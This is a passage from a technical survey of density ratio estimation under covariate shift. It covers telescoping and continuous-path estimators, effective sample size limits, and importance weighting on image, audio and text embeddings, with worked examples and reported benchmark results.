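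On the problem with the very narrow normal distribution, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other and equals an average log density ratio. For normal variables with 320 dimensions in total, telescoping was accurate up to about 80 nats of mutual information, while a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20.

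A third experiment estimated the density of handwritten digit images from its ratio to a known noise distribution. Scores are in bits per pixel, and lower is better. Gaussian noise, which is far from the image distribution, scored 2.01 alone. A single classifier improved this to between 1.96 and 2.01, depending on how the score was calculated, and telescoping improved it to between 1.35 and 1.39. When the noise came from a neural model that already fitted the images well, the two distributions were close and telescoping hardly helped, with both methods scoring about 1.09.

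### Evaluating a classifier away from its training data

Each telescoping classifier learns from two neighbouring samples, but correcting for covariate shift requires evaluating all of them at the training inputs. The classifier that separates the deployment sample from its nearest intermediate sample may not have learned from any points that resemble those inputs. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but found it caused no problems in their experiments, perhaps because the classifiers shared layers.

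*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three intermediate distributions between two narrow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate on samples from the two end distributions. The product of their ratios was also inaccurate on those samples.

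Their alternative trains one classifier on all the samples at once. It has a class for the deployment inputs, one for the training inputs and one for each of K auxiliary distributions, which should overlap with both populations. In the example above, a single auxiliary distribution is enough, a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails cover both normal distributions. With equal class sizes, the classifier gives class c a probability proportional to exp(h_c(x)). At the minimum of the log loss, these probabilities are correct, so dividing the probability of the deployment class by that of the training class gives

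log w(x) = h_te(x) − h_tr(x).

This holds wherever any of the K + 2 distributions has positive density, provided the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. The auxiliary samples fill the gap between the populations, so the scores there depend on data instead of extrapolation. Malmir and colleagues' classifier for several ad-ranking systems recovers its ratios in the same way, but each of its classes was a real population of interest. Srivastava and colleagues report that their method often markedly outperformed telescoping and other existing estimators at estimating ratios, estimating mutual information, and learning representations.

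### From a chain to a continuous path

Telescoping also becomes expensive as the chain grows, because each extra step adds another output to train and evaluate. Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, take the number of steps to infinity. Let p_t be a path of distributions that starts at p_te when t = 0 and ends at p_tr when t = 1. The sum of log ratios becomes an integral:

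log w(x) = −∫ ∂_t log p_t(x) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

The time score, ∂_t log p_t(x), is the rate at which the log density at x changes along the path. If each feature's mean in the 768-feature example falls steadily from 0.1 to 0 along the path, the time score is −0.1 Σ_k x_k + 0.01d(1 − t). The negative of its integral is 0.1 Σ_k x_k − 0.005d, which is log w(x).

A single network s(x, t) learns the time score. The obvious loss, the average squared difference between s and the true time score, requires knowing the true score. Integration by parts removes it and, with equal weight on all times, leaves

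E[s(x, t)² + 2 ∂_t s(x, t)] + 2 E_te[s(x, 0)] − 2 E_tr[s(x, 1)],

where the first expectation is over random times and inputs from p_t. All of these averages can come from samples. After training, a numerical integrator computes log ŵ(x) to whatever precision the user chooses.

The best classifier for two distributions separated by a small time Δt gives a probability of about ½ + ¼ ∂_t log p_t(x) Δt that x came from the later one. Learning the time score, ∂_t log p_t(x), therefore still amounts to training infinitely many classifiers that can barely beat chance. Choi and colleagues compared the methods on two-dimensional normal distributions whose means differed by 4 in each coordinate. Telescoping improved as they raised the number of intermediate distributions from 4 to 9, and the continuous version was more accurate still.

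The continuous version doesn't automatically remove the mismatch that Srivastava and colleagues identified. Evaluating the integral at one training input x requires s(x, t) at every time, including times near 0, when the path's samples may be far from x. Choi and colleagues reduce this problem by also learning how the log density changes with x, so they can integrate along paths through regions where both populations have data.

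### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps the continuous path and tries to make it easier to learn, more stable or less compute-intensive to evaluate. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) addresses the training target, because the time score of the whole population is unknown. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes the conditional objective as equivalent to matching the unknown score. It also notes that a telescoping chain with few steps leaves part of the original gap.

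In theory, any sufficiently regular path between the two populations gives the same integral, but some paths are harder to learn, so the choice of path matters. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) deals with populations whose supports, the regions where their densities are positive, barely intersect. Simple mixing leaves the ratio ill-defined for such populations, so the method adds random noise along the path to cover more of the space between them. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) proposes choosing the path to minimize variance.

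*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) aims to reduce computation by approximating the whole integral in a single step, partly analytically. Earlier methods evaluate the network at many time points for each input. However, in October 2026 Liu still described ratio estimation as often fragile when the two distributions are far apart.

### What bridging leaves unchanged

Intermediate distributions improve the estimate of w(x) but do not change w(x). In the example with 768 features, each of the four parts of the shift would on its own leave an effective share of about 0.62, but the product of the four ratios is still the original weight, with an effective share of 0.0005.

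The KL divergence limits what any estimator can achieve. By the reweighting identity, the training average of w(x)² equals the deployment average of w(x), which is at least exp(KL) by Jensen's inequality. The effective share of the sample is therefore at most exp(−KL). At 20 nats, where Rhodes and colleagues found that single classifiers begin to fail, a billion training inputs have an effective sample size of at most about 2. In their 320-dimensional problem with 80 nats, which telescoping solved accurately, the effective share would be about 10⁻⁷¹.

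Transforming the inputs with an invertible function does not help either. It leaves the ratio unchanged at every input, so it cannot change the KL divergence or the effective sample size, which depend only on the ratio's values. Kimura and Hino describe featurized density ratio estimation, which maps both samples into a common space, as bringing the distributions closer together, but Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map cannot reduce the discrepancy. Such a map can still make the ratio easier for a particular model to fit, though Srivastava and colleagues found that the method did not work well on their problems.

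The published successes also come from applications that tolerate errors too large for importance weighting. In estimating mutual information, an error of 1 nat in a total of 80 is about 1%, but the same error in log ŵ(x) makes a training example's weight wrong by a factor of 2.7. Telescoping and its successors are most likely to help with covariate shift when the divergence is a few nats or less, so that some effective sample remains. For larger shifts, they can at least show that weighting will fail. The average of log ŵ(x) over held-out deployment inputs estimates the KL divergence, and if it is 5 nats, the effective sample size is at most 0.7% of the training sample size.

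## Estimating the ratio for images and text embeddings

The standard estimators fail on raw images, audio and text, so most users first pass every input through an encoder, usually a neural network trained for another task. The encoder turns each input into an embedding, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. Users then apply one of the four methods to the two sets of embeddings. Unless the encoder is invertible, the resulting ratio generally differs from w(x), and weighting by it is valid only under an extra condition.

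### The ratio after an encoder

Let φ be a fixed encoder and z = φ(x) the embedding of x. Write w_φ(z) for the density of z in deployment divided by its density in training. For any function h of the embedding, the reweighting identity holds with either ratio:

E_te[h(z)] = E_tr[w(x) h(z)] = E_tr[w_φ(z) h(z)].

Both equalities hold for every h, which is only possible if

w_φ(z) = E_tr[w(x) | φ(x) = z].

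The encoded ratio at z is therefore the average of the true weights over the training inputs that the encoder maps to z. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, use this fact to compare weighting before and after encoding. Splitting the variance of w(x) into a part between embeddings and a part within them gives

Var_tr[w(x)] = Var_tr[w_φ(z)] + E_tr[Var_tr(w(x) | z)].

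The last term cannot be negative, so encoding cannot increase the variance of the true weights or lower the effective sample size. In the earlier example, the means of 768 independent features all rise by 0.1, and the effective share of the sample is 0.0005. An encoder that keeps only 50 of the features raises the share to 0.61. The share rises by the same amount even if the 718 dropped features matter, so a large effective sample size is not evidence that the encoder is suitable.

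### When encoded weights are valid

Let m(x) be a model's expected loss at input x. Subtracting the encoded estimate of its deployment loss from the true value leaves

E_tr[w(x) m(x)] − E_tr[w_φ(z) m(x)] = E_tr[Cov_tr(w(x), m(x) | z)].

The encoded weights give the right answer if, among inputs with the same embedding, the true weight is uncorrelated with the loss. Either of two conditions guarantees this for a model that predicts from z alone:

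- **The embedding keeps everything relevant to the output.** Inputs with the same z then have the same expected loss.
- **The embedding keeps everything that shifted.** Inputs with the same z then have the same true weight.

In both cases, the distribution of the output given z is the same in training and deployment. This is the covariate shift assumption applied to embeddings, and it does not follow from p(y|x) being unchanged. If the model takes the whole input and z is used only to compute the weights, the first condition is stricter, because z must keep everything that affects the model's loss.

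Suppose 20% of the photographs used to train a classifier are dim and 10% are blurred. In deployment, 40% are dim and 50% are blurred, and the two defects are independent in both populations. The classifier misclassifies 5% of bright, sharp photographs. Dimness adds 10 percentage points to the error rate and blur adds 30, so the true deployment error is 24%. The table shows what happens when the encoder keeps only some of the information about dimness and blur, and the density ratio of the embeddings is known exactly.

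| What the encoder keeps | Effective share of the sample | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting and blur | 0.29 | 24% |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 22% |
| Lighting only | 0.80 | 12% |
| Neither | 1.00 | 10% |

With an encoder that discards blur, dim photographs get a weight of 2 and bright ones a weight of 0.75. The weighted embeddings match the deployment embeddings exactly, so every check on the embeddings passes. But the weighted error estimate captures only 2 of the 14 points by which the error rises in deployment. If blur had no effect on the classifier, this encoder would be the best choice, because it would give the correct error rate with an effective share of 0.80 instead of 0.29.

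For binary outputs and the logistic loss, Jiao and colleagues show that if the model's scores lie between −b and b, the encoded estimate is off by at most b times the change in the probability of the positive class given z, averaged over deployment. They also prove that if z keeps everything relevant to the output in the training population, it does so in deployment as well. Users can therefore look for violations in labelled training data by predicting the loss from z, then adding information that the encoder may have dropped, such as a blur score or a second encoder's embedding. If the prediction improves on held-out examples, z has left out something relevant, and the weights will be wrong if the omitted information has also shifted in a way that z does not capture.

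Weighting losses by the density ratio of features gives an unbiased estimate only if the output given the features is distributed the same way in both populations. This condition is easy to overlook in domain adaptation, where many methods train the encoder to make the two populations look alike. Kaichao You and colleagues choose between such models by weighting held-out losses with the ratio of each model's own features. They argue that these weights vary less than weights on raw inputs and that the estimate is unbiased, but similar-looking features do not ensure that the condition holds. For example, an encoder that gives every input the same embedding makes the populations look identical, so every weight is 1 and the losses are not corrected.

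You et al. also reduce the variance with a control variate, a quantity whose expected value is already known. They use the average weight, whose expected value is 1. The corrected estimate is the average weighted loss plus η times the average weight minus 1, that is, η × (average weight − 1), where η is minus the covariance between weighted loss and weight, divided by the variance of the weight. In the two-group example, η is −0.5. When a training sample contained 24 inputs from group B instead of 20, the true ratios averaged 1.075 and gave an error estimate of 28.75%. The correction subtracts 3.75 points, which gives the true error of 25%. The correction removes sampling noise, but not the bias from a discarded feature.

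### Invertible flows

An encoder that loses no information satisfies both conditions. In *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) use a normalizing flow, a neural network built from invertible steps. They train it on the pooled samples so that its outputs follow a standard normal distribution, then encode both samples and apply any ratio estimator to the encodings. An invertible map multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so w_φ(φ(x)) = w(x) exactly.

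Such a map can help only by making the ratio easier to fit. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional normal distributions whose means differ by 3 in each coordinate. A classifier given the raw inputs estimated the ratio poorly, but one given the outputs of a separately trained flow did much better. An invertible network trained only to classify the samples did not help, so invertibility alone does not explain the gain. Choi and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from compressing the data into a standard normal shape, but leave the theory to later work.

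The covariate-shift results depend on the estimator. On a breast cancer data set with nine features, KMM after the flow gave a lower test error than KMM on the raw inputs at nearly every setting of the classifier's penalty, but the flow did not improve KLIEP. On a wine data set, at one typical setting, the error was 26.0% with the flow, 26.2% without it and 25.7% with no weights.

The image experiments test the weights in other uses. One experiment resamples generated digits to resemble a target set with inverted colours. With equally large samples, 73% of the resampled images had the target colours when the weights came from the flow, compared with 53% when they came from raw pixels. Another experiment assigns weights to synthetic characters that supplement a small training set. Classification accuracy was 78.4% with weights from the flow, 76.5% with weights from raw pixels and 76.7% with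 equal weights. The main drawback is the need to train a generative model that fits both samples, which is hard for large images.

### Subspaces and projection pursuit

A flow keeps all the dimensions, so it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed in high dimensions. Subspace methods assume that the ratio depends on x only through a few linear combinations of its features. They search for those combinations and estimate the ratio on them alone. If the assumption is right, the projection loses no information about the shift, and the density ratio of the projected data equals w(x).

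Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, consider this assumption too restrictive and model the ratio as a product:

ŵ(x) = f_1(a_1ᵀx) × f_2(a_2ᵀx) × ... × f_K(a_Kᵀx).

Each a_k is a direction and each f_k is a function of one variable. The algorithm adds one factor at a time, keeping the earlier factors fixed and choosing the next direction and function to minimise uLSIF's squared-error objective for the whole product. For a given direction, the coefficients of f_k have a closed form like uLSIF's, and gradient steps improve the direction. The user stops adding factors when the objective stops falling on held-out data.

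Each function has only one input, so the number of features does not appear in the exponents of the convergence theorem. However, the theorem bounds the distance to the best product built in this stepwise way, not to w(x), and errors in early factors carry over into later ones. The theorem also assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded set and that the functions are bounded away from zero.

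Wang and colleagues tested the method on five regression data sets with an artificial shift. The table shows squared prediction error divided by the variance of the outputs, averaged over 15 runs.

| Weights | Abalone | Spotify | Cancer mortality | Computer activity | Diamond prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.544 | 0.582 | 0.704 | 0.278 | 0.231 |
| uLSIF | 0.525 | 0.582 | 0.704 | 0.668 | 0.239 |
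| KLIEP | 0.531 | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.302 | 0.228 |
| Domain classifier | 0.535 | 0.579 | 0.691 | 0.273 | 0.183 |
| Subspace search | 0.520 | 0.564 | 0.672 | 0.318 | 0.220 |
| Flow | 0.586 | 0.615 | 0.664 | 0.294 | 0.233 |
| Projection pursuit | 0.514 | 0.559 | 0.661 | 0.199 | 0.133 |

Projection pursuit had the lowest error of these methods on all five data sets, while the flow was worse than no weighting on four. But the experimental design favours methods that search for projections. The chance of selecting an example for training depended on one random linear combination of its features, so the true ratio depended only on that projection.

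A second test estimated the mutual information between two normal vectors from 5,000 samples. With 20 strongly correlated pairs of variables, the true value is 10.2 nats. The average error was 3.0 for projection pursuit, 8.7 for the flow, 9.2 for subspace search and 10.2 for uLSIF, which therefore detected almost none of the mutual information. Here too the true ratio is exactly a product of one-dimensional functions. These experiments used tabular and simulated data, so they don't show whether a few projections can describe the shift between two sets of image or text embeddings.

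### Representations learned from the labels

Jiao and colleagues aim for the other condition, an embedding that keeps what is relevant to the output and drops the rest. Their method has three stages, each with its own independent data:

1. Train an encoder on labelled training examples so that the embedding depends strongly on the output. A penalty pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution.
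2. Train a domain classifier on the embeddings of both populations and convert its odds to weights, with a limit on how large or small they can be.
3. Fit the predictor to weighted embeddings of further labelled examples.

An encoder can fit its training examples more closely than new ones. If those examples are also used to estimate the ratio, a domain classifier may learn to distinguish them from new examples, and the resulting weights would reflect the encoder's overfitting instead of the covariate shift. Using separate data to estimate the ratio avoids this problem.

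The main theorem assumes that the ratio lies between two positive constants and that the fitted encoder keeps everything relevant. Suppose the inputs have p features, the embedding has d dimensions, and all the functions involved have smoothness β. With n examples in each of the last two stages, the predictor's excess loss shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. If the weights come from the raw inputs, p replaces d in the exponent. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data for a 10-dimensional embedding and about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as much for 100 raw features.

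The original dimension, p, matters again when the theory accounts for learning the encoder. A second theorem adds a term for the encoder's error, which shrinks more slowly when p is larger. The method therefore shifts part of the difficulty of high dimension from the unlabelled samples to the labelled ones.

Encoding also helps when the ratio is known, because it removes weight variation that has nothing to do with the output. Jiao and colleagues calculate the gain for a predictor that outputs a constant, in a model where the output depends on one feature. Each feature x_j lies between 0 and 1, and its density changes by a factor of 1 + τ_j(2x_j − 1). If the weights use the full ratio, each irrelevant feature multiplies the leading term of the excess loss by 1 + τ_j²/3. With 20 irrelevant features and τ_j = 0.5, weighting on raw inputs gives about five times the excess loss of weighting on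 encoded inputs.

The experiments compare four variants. The table shows accuracy in deployment, as a percentage.

| Data | Encoder, weights on embeddings | Encoder, weights on raw inputs | Encoder, no weights | No encoder, weights on raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (simulated) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
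| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech (images) | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Weighting on embeddings was the best variant every time, but on the image data most of the improvement over the last column came from the encoder, and the weights added only 2.3 points. The accuracies are averages of ten runs, reported without standard errors. On the breast cancer data, the best two results differ by 1/64, which would be one example if the test set had 64 examples. The theory covers the unmodified weights, but the experiments raise them to a power of at most 1, which makes them more even.

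Office-Caltech contains photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, including a webcam and a shopping site. When the network started from random parameters, the three-stage method was competitive with ten others and often the best. When it started from parameters pretrained on a large image collection, as is usual, ordinary unweighted training was more accurate on eight of ten transfers between sources. For instance, training on the other three sources and testing on the shopping-site images gave 95.8% accuracy without weights and 85.9% with the three-stage method. Jiao and colleagues, who report these results, note that the data may not satisfy covariate shift. The experiment compares complete training procedures, so the weights may not have caused the lower accuracy, but the results don't support replacing good pretrained features with an encoder trained this way.

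### Frozen embeddings

The simplest option is to train a logistic domain classifier on embeddings from an existing encoder, which is left unchanged. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, using a network that recognises 15 kinds of acoustic scene. Each audio clip's embedding was the 100 values in the network's last hidden layer. Their deployment pool contained 1,620 ten-second clips. They treated only 50 to 1,550 of them as labelled and used weights to estimate the network's accuracy on the whole pool.

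Five rules chose the clips to label, and the experiment ran 500 times for each combination of rule and sample size. The results varied by rule:

- **Random choice.** The unweighted accuracy was right on average. The two alternatives to logistic regression, described below, overestimated it slightly when labels were few, although the correct weights are all 1.
- **Clips far apart from each other.** The unweighted accuracy was too low. Logistic regression came closest to the truth with up to 300 labels, both for this rule and for a variant that avoids isolated clips.
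- **Central clips of clusters.** Logistic regression overcorrected and gave an accuracy well above the truth, while the two alternatives stayed close to it.
- **Clips on which the network was least confident.** No method corrected the estimate.

The last failure is expected when the positivity condition is not met. Clips with confident predictions had almost no chance of selection, so the labelled sample contained nothing to represent them. The set-up may also explain why logistic regression made no correction here. The deployment sample included the labelled clips, so each of them appeared in the classifier's data twice, once in each class. If a classifier can separate the labelled clips from the rest, it fits best by giving every labelled clip a probability near one half, which makes all the weights equal.

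One alternative divided two kernel density estimates. This was unstable in 100 dimensions, so Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues first reduced the embeddings to eight principal components. The other weighted each clip by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the labelled sample, divided by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the pool. In d dimensions, density is inversely proportional to this distance raised to the power d, so the weight is closer to the d-th root of the density ratio than to the ratio itself. In ten dimensions, a true weight of 10 would become about 1.26, which helps explain why these corrections were mild.

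The experiment favoured embeddings in one respect, because the non-random rules chose clips by their position in the feature space or by the network's predictions, which are functions of the embedding. The embedding therefore kept everything that shifted. A change of microphone could alter the sound in ways that the embedding only partly records, and the embedding would then miss part of the shift.

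### Ratios from a CLIP-like model

Models such as CLIP learn embeddings of images and captions by predicting which caption belongs to which image. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, point out that this training already estimates a density ratio. If v_x is the embedding of image x and v_t that of text t, a well-trained model satisfies

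p(x | t) / p(x) = exp(a ⟨v_x, v_t⟩) / Z(t),

where a is a learned scale and Z(t) does not depend on the image. Someone who wants a model for pet photographs can therefore embed the prompt "A photo of pets" and weight each training image by exp(a⟨v_x, v_t⟩), with no deployment images and no new estimator.

This requires deployment images to be distributed approximately like the images the model associates with the prompt, and training images to be distributed approximately like those the model learned from. In the experiment, Uchiyama and colleagues started with the weights of a model trained on one collection, LAION, and used them to train a new model on another, CC12M. Any difference between the two collections therefore remains in the weights.

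Weighted training improved the new model's recognition of food, pets and flowers, using a separate prompt for each. On pets, accuracy after four to six passes over the data was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. But Uchiyama and colleagues trained with the full weights raised to the power 0.1, because they reduced the learned scale from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow. An image whose similarity to the prompt is 0.1 higher than another's therefore gets 2.7 times the weight instead of 22,000 times.

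They expect a larger scale to bring further gains, but a falling effective sample size may limit them. If the similarities were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the effective sample size as a share of the data would be 0.91 at a scale of 10 and 0.0001 at a scale of 100. At a scale of 100, 12 million images would have an effective sample size of about 1,500. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mild weighting towards a topic helps than that a CLIP-like model gives accurate density ratios.

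### How the four estimators behave on embeddings

The scale of the embeddings affects every method. Many encoders give embeddings of length 1, for which the Gaussian kernel becomes

K(z, z′) = exp(−(1 − cos θ) / σ²),

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. Suppose nearly all the cosines lie between 0.6 and 0.8. With σ = 1, the kernel values lie between 0.67 and 0.82, so KMM, KLIEP and uLSIF can hardly tell inputs apart. With σ = 0.3, they range from 0.01 to 0.11. The widths to try should therefore come from the observed distances between embeddings, and a width that suited one encoder may be useless for another.

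Reducing the dimension first makes kernels more informative, but the reduction, like any encoder, can discard the shift. Principal components keep the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the ones that shifted. In the 768-feature example, the first eight components of the deployment sample alone are essentially arbitrary directions and keep about 1% of the squared shift. Components of the pooled samples work better here. If the two samples are the same size, the shift raises the variance along its own direction from 1 to 2.9, so with enough data that direction becomes the first component. With real embeddings, the leading components can still miss a small shift if content varies more.

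KMM and KLIEP can also work without Gaussian kernels. KMM with a linear kernel weights the training data to match the test data's average embedding, and so does log-linear KLIEP with the embedding's coordinates as features. Both miss changes that leave the average embedding the same, such as a topic splitting into two opposite extremes. uLSIF has a closed-form solution with any features, but its weights can be negative when the features are raw coordinates instead of kernels.

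The main choice in logistic regression is the strength of the penalty. In an embedding scaled to length 1 with 768 coordinates, a typical coordinate is about 0.036. The coefficients must therefore be about 28 times as large as for standardised coordinates to produce the same odds, which makes a penalty on their squares 768 times as large. As a result, a software default that is reasonable for standardised features can make all the importance weights nearly equal. Standardising the coordinates, or searching a wide range of penalties by held-out log loss, helps avoid this. If the penalty is too weak, the classifier can separate the samples by chance. Its probabilities still need a calibration check.

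### Classifiers that find the wrong difference

Fine-tuning the whole encoder to tell the samples apart lets the domain classifier use any systematic difference between them, including image file compression or text formatting. The resulting weights may be useless even if the classifier estimates w(x) accurately.

Suppose 99% of deployment documents contain HTML markup but only 1% of training documents do, and the markup is unrelated to the label and the model's errors. The correct weights include a factor of 99 for training documents with markup and about 0.01 for those without. This factor alone reduces the effective sample size to about 1% of the actual sample size. If no training document contained markup, the ratio would be undefined for documents with markup, even though the training data might cover every relevant kind of document.

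The remedy is to remove the difference before estimating the ratio, for example by stripping the markup from both samples or saving all images with the same compression. Like using an encoder that discards information, this is valid only if the discarded information does not affect the loss. Users can test this on labelled training data by adding markup to some documents, or compressing some images, and measuring whether the model makes more errors. If it does, removing the difference would hide part of the deployment error.

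A frozen encoder may ignore some of these cues. Its user doesn't know which, but the training objective gives some indication. An encoder trained to predict the label tends to keep what is relevant, while one trained to separate the samples tends to keep what shifted, even if it is irrelevant. An encoder trained to make the samples indistinguishable has no such reason to do either.

### Evidence for text

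Direct evidence is much weaker for text embeddings than for images and audio. None of the five representation studies compared here uses a ratio of text embeddings to correct a text model for covariate shift. Uchiyama and colleagues come closest because they also estimate how an image changes the distribution of captions, but they use that ratio to measure how informative an image is and to select training data, not to weight text examples.

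The text experiments described earlier used words and similar features, and weighting helped in only some of them. Embeddings from language models are dense and strongly correlated, unlike word counts, so weighting may work better or worse with them.

The derivations above apply to text, but they do not show whether a given text encoder satisfies the validity condition. A sentence encoder trained to capture topic might discard information about spelling errors or document length, both of which can affect a classifier's accuracy. A practitioner can test for this by selecting labelled documents with probabilities that depend on the suspected feature, estimating the ratio from the embeddings, and comparing the weighted error with the actual error on the target data.
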